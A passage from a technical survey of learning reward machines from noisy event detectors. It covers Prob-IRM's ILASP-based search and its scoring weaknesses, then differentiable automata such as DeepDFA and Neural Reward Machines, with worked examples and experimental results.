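4. It merges duplicates into one example and multiplies the penalty by the number of copies.

More probable traces appear more often among the samples. If an episode succeeded with coffee detected at probability 0.65 and the office detected reliably, on average 6.5 of the ten samples are {coffee}, {office} and the other 3.5 are just {office}. All ten are labelled "goal", so about 35% of them falsely show an agent succeeding without coffee. Using the outcome to correct them by Bayes' rule would require assuming a particular reward machine, and Prob-IRM uses only the detector's probabilities to sample traces.

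These errors are harder to handle than random ones. In synthetic tests by Law and colleagues, ILASP was well over 90% accurate with 20% of the examples mislabelled. Random errors partly cancel out because they support no particular set of rules. When sampling drops a coffee detection from a successful episode, the resulting example always supports the same wrong machine, which is also smaller than the correct one.

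Adding the beginnings of traces as examples can multiply mistakes. After a true coffee detection, a false office detection might produce the sample {coffee}, {office}, {mail}, {office}. The beginning {coffee}, {office} then becomes an incomplete example that contradicts the correct machine.

Compression limits which tasks the method can learn. It reduces "coffee, nothing, coffee" to a single "coffee", so the examples can't express a task that requires two visits to the coffee machine with no other event in between. The agent runs the learned machine on every step, without compression. If the machine reacts to empty or repeated labels, it may behave differently than it did on the compressed examples ILASP used to score it.

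### What the search optimises

A grounded trace drawn from episode $i$ fits machine $M$ with probability $C_i(M)$, the expected consistency. If each sample from that episode carries a penalty $w_i$, the expected penalty over ten samples per episode is

$$10\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(1-C_i(M)\bigr).$$

With equal weights, this is proportional to one minus the average expected consistency. Apart from the effects of machine size, compression and the added examples, the search therefore approximately maximises the linear score, which can be higher for a wrong machine than for the correct one even when the probabilities are calibrated. Sampling error matters less because averaging over episodes reduces it. At an expected consistency of 0.65, ten samples estimate one episode's value with a standard error of 0.15, but the average over 100 such episodes has a standard error of only 0.015.

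Users can't switch ILASP to the logarithmic score by changing a setting. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) explains that users can't modify ILASP's scoring function, although its developers have built another system that accepts custom ones. Even in that system, a sum of separate penalties would not be enough, because the logarithm applies to an episode's total consistency. The solver would have to know which samples came from the same episode.

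Prob-IRM divides the penalties for each outcome (goal, failure or incomplete) by the number of examples with that outcome, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Law and colleagues recommend such weights for unbalanced data, because otherwise a learner may treat the whole rare class as noise. In the Coffee task, an agent that explores at random fails more often than it succeeds. When Parac and colleagues turned the balancing off, the first machines captured only the rule about decorations, and learning was slower and less stable.

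Balancing doesn't remove the weakness of the linear score. Suppose successful and incomplete episodes have equal total weight, coffee detections have a probability of 0.65, and office detections are reliable. The Coffee machine leaves 35% of the successful samples unexplained, while a machine that needs only the office explains them all. Let $s$ be the share of incomplete samples from episodes that visit the office with no coffee detection, and $d$ the share from episodes with a false coffee detection before the office. The rest never reach the office, so both machines explain them. The unexplained weight is $0.35+0.65d$ for the Coffee machine and $s+d$ for the simpler one. Ignoring size, the Coffee machine is ahead only if

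$$s>0.35\,(1-d).$$

With $d=0.1$, nearly a third of the incomplete samples must show an office visit without coffee. At a detection probability of 0.8, the required share drops to 18%. In the earlier example with equal weights, any clear negatives were enough because the wrong machine failed on every incomplete episode.

Continued learning can supply the missing evidence. An agent that follows the machine that omits coffee walks straight to the office, its belief in $u_A$ rises above 0.5, and the episode ends without success. Each such episode adds more incomplete examples of the form {office}, until the search selects the Coffee machine.

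### When to search again

With soft labels, a single episode can't contradict the current machine with certainty, so it can't trigger a new search. Prob-IRM instead tracks the log loss of each episode and searches again if the average since the last search exceeds 0.6. An average of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.55 for the true outcome.

The method limits unnecessary changes by requiring a minimum number of episodes between searches and replacing the old machine only if the new one has a better ILASP score. After a replacement, the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

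The agent therefore uses a proper score to decide when to search, but the search itself uses the linear score, which isn't proper, and the two can disagree. Suppose the agent has the machine without coffee and office detections have a probability of 0.99. An office visit that brings no success has a loss of $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$, so the average passes 0.6 and triggers a search once 13% of episodes are of this kind. But if these episodes don't carry enough weight under the linear score, ILASP will return the same machine again. A search can also start when the machine is correct. A success that depends on three detections at 0.8 has a loss of $-3\ln0.8\approx0.67$, so a run of such successes is enough to trigger one. The agent then keeps the correct machine unless another has a better linear score.

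Parac and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 2 on a task with several searches and found little difference in reward. They attribute this to the comparison of ILASP scores, which makes the exact threshold less important.

Another problem is that a trained agent repeats nearly the same route, so it stops producing the incomplete and failed episodes that justify the rest of its machine. A strict learner would still have to explain the old examples, but in Prob-IRM their share of the weight shrinks. To counter this, Prob-IRM generates further examples from the current machine. It lists every path from $u_0$ to a terminal state, takes every subsequence of the edges on that path, and writes each one as a trace with the fewest propositions that satisfy the edges. It then labels each trace with the outcome the current machine gives it. For the path "coffee, then office", the trace {coffee}, {office}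 is labelled as a goal, while {coffee} alone and {office} alone are labelled as incomplete. The machine without coffee can't explain why {office} alone is incomplete.

A wrong machine also generates examples that support it. The machine without coffee, for example, would add {office} as a goal example. Prob-IRM limits this effect by giving generated examples a quarter of the weight of sampled ones. On a WaterWorld task with a detection posterior of 0.8, agents learned substantially faster with generated examples than without them.

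### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in each environment. In OfficeWorld, they used five sets of ten random maps. In WaterWorld, the agent moves among twelve coloured balls, two in each of six colours, and has 150 steps to touch them in the right order. They tuned the settings on the Coffee task and used the same settings for the others.

The detection posteriors were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main tests only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in CoffeeMail, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. Prob-IRM competed with three baselines:

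- an agent with the correct handwritten machine, which also tracked a belief over its states;
- a recurrent network that received the same probabilities but had no machine;
- ISA, which did much worse once the sensors became noisy.

The table compares Prob-IRM with the first two. Its last column gives ILASP's average share of the total running time at posteriors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Task | Prob-IRM against the handwritten machine | Recurrent network | ILASP's share of runtime |
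|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Same final reward, slower to learn | Never succeeds consistently | under 0.01% at all levels |
| CoffeeMail: coffee and mail in any order, then office | Comparable reward | Fails | 0.02%, 0.2%, 0.3% |
| VisitABCD: A, B, C, D in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Fails | 0.2%, 1.8%, 27% |
| RGB: red, green, blue in order | Close at all levels | Much slower | 0.05%, 0.2%, 2.4% |
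| RG-B: red before green, blue at any time | Same reward and speed | Slower, but succeeds | 1.4%, 0.5%, 0.6% |
| RGBC: red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at all levels | No progress | 3.9%, 3.0%, 5.8% |

The lower result on VisitABCD at 0.8 came from one difficult random seed. The recurrent network's failures suggest that a learned machine provides useful memory, since the network had the same probabilities but had no machine. Parac and colleagues measured reward, so these results don't show how often ILASP found the true machine, but they published the learned machines from every run so others could check this.

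The main tests are also fairly easy, because four of the six tasks involve several required events but only one uncertain event. The test with trained classifiers, in which Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than an agent with the correct machine, is more realistic. Its detectors vary in quality, and they both miss events and report false ones, including events irrelevant to the task. The F1 score for decorations ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 over ten training runs. Since both agents fell short of the best possible reward, the detectors and the way both agents used them seem to have reduced reward more than the need to learn the machine did. The test had no agent that learned from thresholded classifier outputs, so it can't show whether the probabilities helped.

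In the 2024 version, Parać and colleagues reported a soft limit at a posterior of about 0.75, and at 0.5 the search timed out. The learner also searched more often as noise increased. The newer version searches about equally often at every noise level, which they attribute to collecting more episodes between searches. They tested it only down to a posterior of 0.8, so it's unclear whether the old limit still holds.

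### Longer tasks and slower searches

Parac and colleagues also varied the length of the VisitABCD task, with sensors at a posterior of 0.8. Agents did well with sequences of up to three locations, but performance started to decline at four and collapsed at five. They attribute this to the chance of an error-free successful trace falling exponentially with task length. If every required detection has a probability of 0.8, a sample from a successful episode contains all of them 51% of the time for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five.

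The linear score probably adds to the problem. A machine that requires only the last location explains 80% of those samples, however long the task is. With five locations, the correct machine explains only 33% of the successful samples. For it to score higher, incomplete episodes in which the agent reaches the last location too early would have to offset this gap of 47 percentage points.

Some useful traces may not reach the solver. The penalties add up to 3,200 by default, and Prob-IRM discards examples with a penalty below 2. If the three outcomes share the total equally, a trace that occurs only once is discarded when its outcome has more than about 530 samples, such as ten from each of 54 episodes. Longer tasks allow more stray detections, so even a sample with every required event may not match any other closely enough to merge with it.

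Noise makes the search slower as well as less reliable. On VisitABCD at 0.8, ILASP took 27% of the running time on average and 75% in the worst run. Parac and colleagues attribute this to examples accumulating during training and to ILASP raising a limit on the score step by step until it finds a solution. With perfect sensors, the correct machine's score is little more than its length. At 0.8, the correct machine leaves about a fifth of the successful samples unexplained. If these samples hold a third of the total penalty, that alone adds about 213 to the score, and ILASP must first rule out every machine with a lower score. RG-B's searches, however, took the largest share of time with perfect sensors.

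Finite penalties also make a common shortcut less effective. When a machine must fit every example, the solver can start with a few and add another only when a candidate fails it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues needed about 9 examples on average for Coffee and 55 for VisitABCD. Law and colleagues explain that with weighted examples, the solver may need to add many similar ones before their combined penalty justifies another rule. Their later version of ILASP reduces this problem by working out which other examples must also fail when one does.

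### Finite penalties and cyclic relearning

ISA finds a machine equivalent to the true one after finitely many searches if its search space contains one. Each new machine fits all earlier counterexamples, so ISA never selects a rejected machine again, and the search space is finite. This argument fails with finite penalties, because a new machine may not fit an example that an earlier one fit.

Parac and colleagues show that the learner can then alternate forever between two wrong machines, even with perfect sensors. In their example, an agent succeeds by reaching either A on its left or B on its right. ILASP picks the machine with the lowest score, which is 6 for each edge plus the penalty for each example the machine fails to accept. The penalties sum to 10, so after one success at each place, both examples have a penalty of 5. A machine that accepts only A scores $6+5=11$, while the correct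 machine has two edges and scores 12, so ILASP picks the machine for A. After another success at B, the rounded penalties are 3 for A and 7 for B. The machine for A now scores 13 and the one for B scores 9, so ILASP switches to the machine for B. It switches back when successes at A become more common again.

The switches become rarer, because each one requires about 22% more successes at one place than at the other. The tenth machine in the sequence takes 7 new episodes to appear, and the hundredth takes about 500 million. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice, partly because trained agents settle on a narrow set of routes. But fewer switches don't improve the machine. In this example the correct machine is never selected, because the penalty for the rarer place never exceeds 5 and including an edge for it adds 6 to the total.

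A larger total penalty solves this problem. With a total of 3,200, adding an edge with one condition and a penalty of 3 is worthwhile if the edge explains just 0.1% of the weight. But a recurring sensor error that accounts for the same small share can also lead to an extra edge. In tests on CoffeeMail, totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too small to solve the task reliably, while higher totals led to more reward on average but more variation between runs. The total also stays fixed as episodes accumulate, so more data don't reduce the relative penalty for an extra state, whereas they would under minimum description length.

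### Events that depend on one another in time

In the building where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, Prob-IRM drops the coffee step even if the traces have no errors. Parac and colleagues call this *overgeneralisation*.

They suggest that noise could occasionally help. A false office detection before the agent reaches the coffee machine can add the incomplete example {office}, which supports the coffee step. But noise in the coffee sensor has the opposite effect, because samples that lose the coffee detection add {office} as a goal. Which effect is stronger depends on the two sensors and on how often the agent fails to finish.

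Training on several maps is more dependable. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used 50 random OfficeWorld maps for each task, so that some would offer a route to the office without coffee. They point out that if a task had no failures, a designer choosing maps by hand would need at most one for each path to the accepting state. When the agent has only one map, Parac and colleagues propose adding negative examples, which are traces that a candidate accepts but the environment can't produce. An earlier method for error-free labels generates such traces up to a fixed length and repeats the search until none remain. The right length depends on the task, and Parac and colleagues think a general solution may require an explicit model of which events cause or enable others.

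## Training a differentiable automaton on soft symbols

Prob-IRM samples definite traces because its solver can't work with probabilities. A differentiable automaton avoids the sampling by replacing each of the machine's yes-or-no transitions with a probability. The loss then changes smoothly with these probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them all at once, in repeated small steps that reduce the loss. In this section the detector stays fixed and only the machine is unknown.

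### One matrix per symbol

A *symbol* is one letter of a machine's input alphabet, and exactly one symbol occurs at each step. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, give each symbol $s$ a transition matrix $T_s$, whose entry in row $u$ and column $u'$ is the probability that $s$ moves the machine from $u$ to $u'$. An output matrix $O$ holds the probability of each reward value in each state. If the detector gives symbol $s$ the probability $x_t(s)$ at step $t$, the belief (a row vector) and the predicted reward are

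$$b_t=\sum_s x_t(s)\,b_{t-1}T_s,\qquad \hat r_t=b_tO.$$

The next belief is therefore a weighted sum with one term per symbol. Suppose a half-trained machine is in $u_0$ with probability 1, "coffee" moves it to $u_1$ with probability 0.6, and "nothing" leaves it in $u_0$. If the detector assigns probability 0.65 to "coffee" and 0.35 to "nothing", the belief in $u_1$ becomes $0.65\times0.6=0.39$.

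When every row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the machine is deterministic and the formula reduces to the recursive belief update. Like that update, it wrongly treats repeated readings of the same object as independent. Unlike in the earlier definition, rewards here are attached to states rather than transitions. A machine that gives a reward for entering a state but not for staying in it would therefore need two copies of that state. The Coffee machine doesn't need a second copy because the episode ends at $u_A$.

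The training loss is the cross-entropy between predicted and observed rewards, with each distinct reward value treated as a class. This is a proper score, unlike the one that Prob-IRM's search optimises. If the only observation is the outcome of the episode, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to one entry of $T_s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial T_s(u,u')}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_t b_{t-1}(u)\,x_t(s)\,\beta_t(u'),$$

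where $C$ is the expected consistency and $\beta_t(u')$ is the probability of reaching the observed outcome from $u'$. Multiplied by the entry itself, this is the expected number of times the machine made that move, given the outcome. Gradient training thus uses a known success to settle a doubtful coffee detection, which Prob-IRM's sampling step can't do.

### Temperature and the discrete machine

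The entries of each row must be positive and sum to 1. The learner stores unrestricted scores $W_s$ and converts each row with a softmax at *temperature* $\tau$:

$$T_s(u,u')=\frac{e^{W_s(u,u')/\tau}}{\sum_{v}e^{W_s(u,v)/\tau}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first probability exceeds 0.9999. Lowering the temperature during training therefore pushes each row towards a single next state.

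*DeepDFA* uses this design for machines that accept or reject a string of symbols. Training starts at a temperature of 1 because a low starting temperature can prevent the network from learning properly. The temperature is then multiplied by 0.999 after each pass through the data. After training, *DeepDFA* evaluates the matrices at a temperature of $10^{-5}$, which selects the largest entry of each row, and runs Hopcroft's algorithm to merge equivalent states. Rounding an ordinary network only at the end could produce a machine that behaves differently from the trained network.

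In the published experiments, cooling can have contributed only a little. Training stopped after at most 200 passes, so the temperature never fell below $0.999^{200}\approx0.82$. Reaching $10^{-5}$ would have taken about 11,500 passes. Giving the larger of two scores a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 3.8 between them at a temperature of 0.82, compared with 4.6 at a temperature of 1. The paper reports that the soft and rounded machines already had equal accuracy at a temperature of around 0.8, so the rows must have become nearly deterministic mainly because the scores grew apart.

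Rounding can go wrong in two ways. First, small uncertainties accumulate. If each step follows the largest entry with probability 0.95, the soft machine stays on that path for 20 steps only 36% of the time. Second, spare states can divide the probability of a single outcome. Suppose coffee leads from $u_0$ to two equivalent "has coffee" states with probability 0.3 each and back to $u_0$ with probability 0.4. The soft machine moves to "has coffee" with total probability 0.6, but rounding sends it back to $u_0$, and merging the equivalent states afterwards does not correct this.

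Recomputing the loss with the rounded machine on the same soft traces is a simple safeguard. If this loss is much higher than the soft machine's, rounding removed information held in the fractional transitions.

### A single transition of strength θ

The fractional transitions can also absorb the detector's errors. In the earlier case, every episode contains one detection, the event really occurs in 65% of episodes, and the agent reaches the goal in exactly those episodes. Suppose the machine has one learnable number $\theta$, the probability that the event moves it from $u_0$ to $u_A$. Without the event, it stays in $u_0$.

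If a calibrated detector supplies 0.65, the machine predicts success with probability $0.65\,\theta$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the actual success rate:

$$0.65\,\theta=0.65\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=1.$$

The learner has found the true deterministic transition. If it first rounds the detection to "true", the prediction is $\theta$ itself and the best value of $\theta$ is 0.65, so the machine now contains the detector's error rate. If an overconfident detector supplies 0.9, the prediction is $0.9\,\theta$ and the best value is $0.65/0.9\approx0.72$.

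| Input to the learner | Predicted success | Best θ | Lowest loss | Loss after rounding θ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 0.65 | $0.65\,\theta$ | 1 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Overconfident, 0.9 | $0.9\,\theta$ | 0.72 | 0.647 | 0.874 |
| Hard label | $\theta$ | 0.65 | 0.647 | infinite |

All three fits have the same training loss, so only the check after rounding shows whether the machine has absorbed detector error.

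A fitted value of 0.65 could also come from a transition that really is random. Velasquez and colleagues' coffee machine, which makes weak coffee 10% of the time, would give $\theta=0.9$ even with perfect labels. A learner with hard labels can't tell a random transition from a deterministic one observed through an unreliable sensor.

Rounding gives the hard-label learner the correct value here, because 0.65 is closer to 1 than to 0. It fails when the detection posterior is below 0.5, as with the office sensor, which had error rates of 1% and a posterior of 0.48. A learner that took this sensor's reports as true would fit $\theta=0.48$ and round it to 0, removing the edge, while one that used the probability 0.48 would still fit $\theta=1$.

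Training on hard labels can also prevent cooling from making transitions deterministic. With two possible next states, a transition weight of 0.65 requires a score gap of $\tau\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62\,\tau$. As the temperature falls, gradient descent can shrink the scores at the same rate and keep the transition fractional. With calibrated inputs, the best weight is 1 at every temperature, so cooling and training both move the weight toward 1.

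The example assumed that the machine never moves to $u_A$ without the event. Let $\varphi$ be the probability that the "no event" symbol also moves it there. When every reading is 0.65, the condition becomes $0.65\,\theta+0.35\,\varphi=0.65$. The true values, $\theta=1$ and $\varphi=0$, satisfy it, but so does $\theta=\varphi=0.65$, which describes a machine that ignores the event. Adding episodes with a calibrated reading of 0.02 gives a second equation, and only the true values satisfy both. A learner therefore needs readings at different levels of confidence.

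Variation in the readings also affects the loss. If half the detections have probability 0.65 and half 0.99, soft inputs still give $\theta=1$, with a loss of 0.35. Hard labels give $\theta=0.82$ and a loss of 0.47, because a single transition strength can't match both probabilities.

An underconfident detector causes a different error. If it reports 0.5 for events that occur 65% of the time, $\theta$ would have to be 1.3 to match that rate. Because $\theta$ cannot exceed 1, the fit can improve further only if $\varphi$ rises to 0.3, and the machine then appears to reward the agent when nothing happened.

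### From propositions to symbols

Ansarifard and colleagues state that a reward machine's propositions can serve as symbols only if exactly one of them is true at every step. *Neural Reward Machines* meets this condition in a Minecraft-like grid by adding a fifth symbol, "empty cell", to pickaxe, gem, door and lava.

The same method works in OfficeWorld if no cell has two marks. Eight propositions and an empty symbol require nine matrices, or 900 transition entries for ten states. If the jointly calibrated probabilities are 0.65 for coffee, 0.01 for the office, 0.10 for a decoration and 0 for every other proposition, the empty symbol gets the remaining 0.24. But separate sensors can produce probabilities that sum to more than 1, such as 0.65 for coffee and 0.84 for a decoration when both fire. Rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the input valid, but not necessarily calibrated.

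If propositions can be true at the same time, each of the 256 combinations of eight propositions becomes a symbol, and the automaton needs 25,600 transition entries for ten states or 2.56 million for a hundred. The product formula gives the probability of each symbol, but it relies on the independence assumption that caused trouble for coffee and decorations. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses this conversion for automata with 16 or 64 transitions from each state.

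The computation is manageable at these sizes, but the loss of shared structure is a more serious problem. An edge formula such as "coffee, and not office, and not decoration" applies whether or not the label includes mail. With separate matrices, evidence about the effect of {coffee} doesn't help the learner find the effect of {coffee, mail}. Rows for combinations that rarely occur stay close to their random starting values, and rounding turns them into arbitrary edges.

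These edges also interfere with minimisation. Hopcroft's algorithm merges two states only if they behave identically on every input, including impossible ones. On a map where no cell has two marks, two "has coffee" states could agree on everything an agent can encounter and still remain separate because of a random edge for {coffee, office}. If the impossible labels were known, the learner could ignore those edges, but the standard algorithm has no option to do so.

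### DeepDFA against exact and recurrent learners

The main tests of *DeepDFA* use one exact symbol per step, with alphabets of two or three symbols. The first benchmark is the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of rules over strings of *a* and *b* whose machines have two to five states. Training strings have up to 30 symbols and test strings 90, so a learner must generalize to longer strings than it saw in training.

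*DeepDFA* compares its method with an exact SAT learner and with a method that trains an ordinary recurrent network and then queries it to build an automaton. With error-free data, *DeepDFA* and the SAT learner both found machines with perfect test accuracy and the correct number of states for all seven languages. The extraction method did so for six languages, but on the remaining one it averaged 91% accuracy and 171 states, when three were enough. The recurrent networks had at least 3,030 weights, compared with 220 for the smallest differentiable automaton.

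The next test flipped 1% of the training outcomes between accept and reject and left the symbols unchanged. The differentiable learner still found every machine exactly. The SAT learner, which must fit every string, ran out of memory on five languages. On the other two, it returned machines with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3. In another test on one language, *DeepDFA* kept perfect test accuracy and about the right number of states with up to 15% of outcomes flipped.

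Random machines with 10, 20 and 30 states are harder. The table gives test accuracy and the average number of states after minimisation, for alphabets of three symbols.

| Target states | Flipped outcomes | *DeepDFA* | SAT learner | Extraction from a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100%, 10.6 | 100%, 10.0 | 97.4%, 296 |
| 20 | 0 | 99.9%, 18.7 | 100%, 18.4 | 69.5%, 390 |
| 30 | 0 | 100%, 28.0 | out of memory | 61.7%, 373 |
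| 10 | 1% | 95.1%, 37.2 | out of memory | 92.0%, 291 |
| 20 | 1% | 96.0%, 34.9 | out of memory | 66.2%, 420 |
| 30 | 1% | 98.7%, 55.1 | out of memory | 60.4%, 339 |

Gradient training was faster than the SAT learner on larger machines. On the 20-state targets, it took 55 seconds on a graphics card, while the SAT learner took 857 seconds on an ordinary processor. With two-symbol alphabets, extraction was nearly as accurate as *DeepDFA*, averaging 99.9% on error-free data and at least 98.2% with flipped outcomes. For 10-state machines with flipped outcomes, extraction reached 98.4% and *DeepDFA* 93.6%. The extracted machines were still too large, averaging between 16 and 359 states.

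The error-free rows make the two neural methods look better than they are, because they average only the best five of ten runs, while the noisy rows average all ten. The noisy rows also show that a machine can be highly accurate and still have the wrong structure. With 1% of outcomes flipped, the learned machine for a 10-state target had 37 states on average, many of which presumably fit noise in the data. The extra states matter little for predicting outcomes, but an agent would have to learn what to do in each of them.

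Flipped outcomes are a mild form of noise for this model. If 1% of outcomes are wrong, the output matrix can assign 0.99 instead of 1 to the correct result and leave the transitions exact. Rounding then restores the 1. Wrong symbols, however, affect the transitions, and their effects can accumulate over a string.

### Tests with noisy symbols

*Visual Reward Machines*, a 2023 workshop paper by Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to learning a reward machine from an imperfect detector. They trained only the automaton, on strings from the seven Tomita languages. They represented each symbol as a vector with a 1 for the true symbol and a 0 for the other, then added Gaussian noise to both entries. The SAT learner received the same data rounded to the nearer symbol. As the noise grew, the differentiable automaton lost accuracy more slowly than the SAT learner. *DeepDFA*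 reports the same pattern in the same kind of test.

The result doesn't show that the soft values helped, because the learner changed along with its input. A SAT learner that failed with 1% of outcomes flipped would probably also fail with noisy symbols. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, rounding gives the wrong symbol about 8% of the time, and 91% of 30-symbol strings contain at least one mistake. There may then be no small machine that fits every string, which a strict learner requires. The missing comparison is the same differentiable automaton trained on the rounded symbols, which would keep the tolerance for errors and remove only the probabilities.

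The noisy vectors weren't calibrated probabilities either. Gaussian noise can make an entry negative or larger than 1. If the two symbols are equally common and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the log odds are the difference between the entries divided by $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the vector (0.6, 0.4) means the first symbol has a probability of 0.69, not 0.6. Converting the vectors this way would have allowed a test on calibrated inputs with almost no extra work.

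Some languages would remain hard even with the right probabilities. One example is a rule that depends on whether *a* has occurred an even number of times. If each recorded symbol is wrong 8% of the time, then after 30 symbols the recorded answer matches the true one only about 50.3% of the time. Soft values preserve more information because they mark which symbols are doubtful, but they can't restore what the sensor never captured. The Coffee task is easier because one reliable coffee detection determines the answer for the rest of the episode.

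Neither paper learned a machine from episodes generated by an agent's policy. The training sets in *DeepDFA* contained nearly equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, whereas an agent's episodes are mostly failures while it explores at random and mostly successes once it has learned the task. *Neural Reward Machines* defines the loss for learning a machine with a known detector but leaves the experiment to future work.

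### Gradient methods from 2025 and 2026

*Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) learns transition matrices for machines whose transitions are random. The symbols and outcomes had no noise. Each string's label recorded whether the target machine's acceptance probability exceeded 0.5. After five passes through the data, the learned networks agreed with the targets on 100% of test decisions for targets with 6 states and 2 symbols (1,000 strings), and on 99.8% for targets with 50 states and 26 symbols (10,000 strings).

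Dhayalkar describes this as exact recovery, but agreement on decisions is a much weaker result. The experiment didn't compare the learned transition matrices with the true ones, and the learnability proposition guarantees only a small error on the training strings. The larger test may also be easy. In a random machine with 50 states, probability spreads over many states within a few steps, so nearly all long strings could have similar acceptance probabilities. If these lie on the same side of 0.5, a network that always outputs the same decision will score well.

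Other recent work simulates a known automaton and uses the gradients to train something other than the automaton. Bozkurt and colleagues train robot controllers on tasks written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Existing software converts each formula into an automaton, and a physics simulator that supplies derivatives lets the gradient pass from the automaton's reward back to the robot's actions. On a pole-balancing task and three walking robots, their method achieved returns up to twice those of standard methods. Performance dropped sharply when they switched the same algorithms to discrete rewards, so the soft transitions seem responsible for much of the gain.

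The simulator in those experiments gave the robot's exact speed and height, so there was no detector noise and the probabilities don't express doubt about what happened. A sigmoid converts the distance from a limit into a number between 0 and 1, so a robot 0.62 units above a height limit receives 0.65 for "above the limit", although the statement is certainly true. These values are useful for gradients, but a learner that treated them as event probabilities would make errors, much as it would with an underconfident detector.

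In 2026, Ansarifard and colleagues used a fixed automaton from *DeepDFA* to train transformers that generate an agent's trajectory. They penalized trajectories likely to break a rule such as "never enter a bomb cell". With a strong penalty, one type of transformer went from always hitting a bomb to never hitting one, and the rate of safe trajectories for another rose from 35% to 50%. The rule was known in advance, the soft symbols came from sampling the transformer's own predictions, and neither symbols nor outcomes were noisy.

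### Local optima and the number of states

The SAT learner either finds a machine with $k$ states that fits the data or proves that none exists. Gradient descent can stop at a poor machine even when a perfect one exists, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that there is none.

A small example shows how training can lose the coffee step. In half the episodes the agent gets coffee, then reaches the office and succeeds, while in the other half it reaches the office without coffee and fails. All labels are correct. Let $a$ be the probability that coffee moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and let $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the office leads to success from $u_0$ and from $u_1$. The machine predicts success with probability $ac+(1-a)b$ in episodes with coffee and $b$ in episodes without it.

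The correct machine has $a=c=1$ and $b=0$. Suppose training has reached $b=0.5$ while $c$ is still at a random starting value of 0.3. Moving to $u_1$ now lowers the probability the machine gives to a successful episode, so training reduces $a$. The gradient for $c$ is proportional to $a$, so $c$ hardly improves as $a$ falls. At $a=0$, no small change lowers the loss. The machine ignores coffee and predicts success with probability 0.5, giving a loss of 0.69 where 0 was possible. A softmax never makes $a$ exactly 0, but progress can become negligibly slow.

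Extra states give the learner more chances to avoid this. If one of them happens to start with a success probability above $b$, the gradient strengthens the path through it. That may explain why *DeepDFA* needs far more states than the target machine has. For a 20-state machine, the best results required at least 70 states and held up to 120, the largest number tested. However, extra states make the split votes described above more likely, and the matrix grows with the square of the number of states.

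Long episodes cause a separate difficulty because the effect of early events fades. If an automaton with two states stays in its current state with probability $p$ on each empty step, then after $t$ such steps the difference between having started in one state and in the other is multiplied by $(2p-1)^t$. At $p=0.6$, ten steps reduce it to a ten-millionth. Even at 0.99, only 0.004% is left after the 500 steps of a long OfficeWorld episode. The learner must therefore learn that empty steps leave the state unchanged before it can learn that coffee mattered hundreds of steps earlier. An older neural model of similar shape, but without the sharpening softmax, exceeded a two-hour limit on nearly all the random machines, which *DeepDFA* attributes to vanishing gradients.

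Initializing the "empty" matrix close to the identity, so that the machine normally stays in its current state, should help in tasks like Coffee. This assumption suits most reward machines, but it would be wrong for a task that counts time steps.

Minimising the trained machine doesn't guarantee the smallest machine that fits the data, as the SAT learner does, because Hopcroft's algorithm finds only the smallest machine equivalent to the trained one. The 37-state machines learned for 10-state targets had already been minimised. *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks* (Aichernig, König and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by adapting the network's size step by step when the number of states is unknown. A failed attempt at a given size still doesn't prove that no machine of that size fits, since the optimiser may have started from a poor initialisation.

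A learner can reduce the risk by training from several random starts and at several sizes, rounding and minimising each result, and comparing the discrete machines by description length on the original soft traces. *DeepDFA* used a simpler test for the Tomita languages, choosing among three sizes by accuracy on a separate set of longer strings and preferring the smaller network in a tie. Those strings had correct symbols and outcomes even when the training data didn't. An agent with an unreliable detector has no such set, so it would have to choose between machines using the same unreliable data it learned from.

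## Training the detector and the machine together

All the methods so far take the detector as given, so its probabilities are evidence about which reward machine is right. The detector can instead be a network trained on the same rewards as the reward machine. The agent then needs no labelled pictures of coffee machines, but the probabilities are no longer independent evidence, because training has adjusted them to make the reward machine fit the rewards.

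When a calibrated detector supplied 0.65 to the machine with a single transition of strength $\theta$, the data forced $\theta=1$. If the detector's output $x$ is also free, the loss requires only that $x\theta=0.65$. The pairs $(x, \theta)$ = (0.65, 1), (0.8, 0.81) and (1, 0.65) all fit equally well, but only the first is calibrated. Cross-entropy favours correct reward probabilities, but not correct event probabilities or event names.

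### A known machine and an unknown detector

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili and colleagues give the agent the correct machine and let it learn the detector. For example, the machine might specify that the agent must reach a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, while the detector has to learn what each of these looks like. The detector starts with random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them to make the predicted rewards match the observed ones. The machine's transition and output matrices stay fixed.

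The experiments use the small Minecraft-like grid with five symbols. In the map version, the agent observes its coordinates. In the image version, it observes a 64-by-64-pixel image of the grid. Every 120 episodes, the agent retrains the detector on recorded episodes for up to 100 passes. The policy receives the observation and the belief over machine states, which is mostly wrong at first and improves as the detector does.

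This works poorly if only completing the task earns a reward. A failed episode would then give the detector almost no feedback, and a success would show only that the last observation was one of the three items. Umili and colleagues therefore use rewards that depend on the distance to the goal in the true machine. That machine has eight states, one for each set of items visited so far, and the rewards separate them into four levels. This is fairly strong supervision because the reward changes as soon as the agent reaches a new item, so the detector mainly has to identify which item it was.

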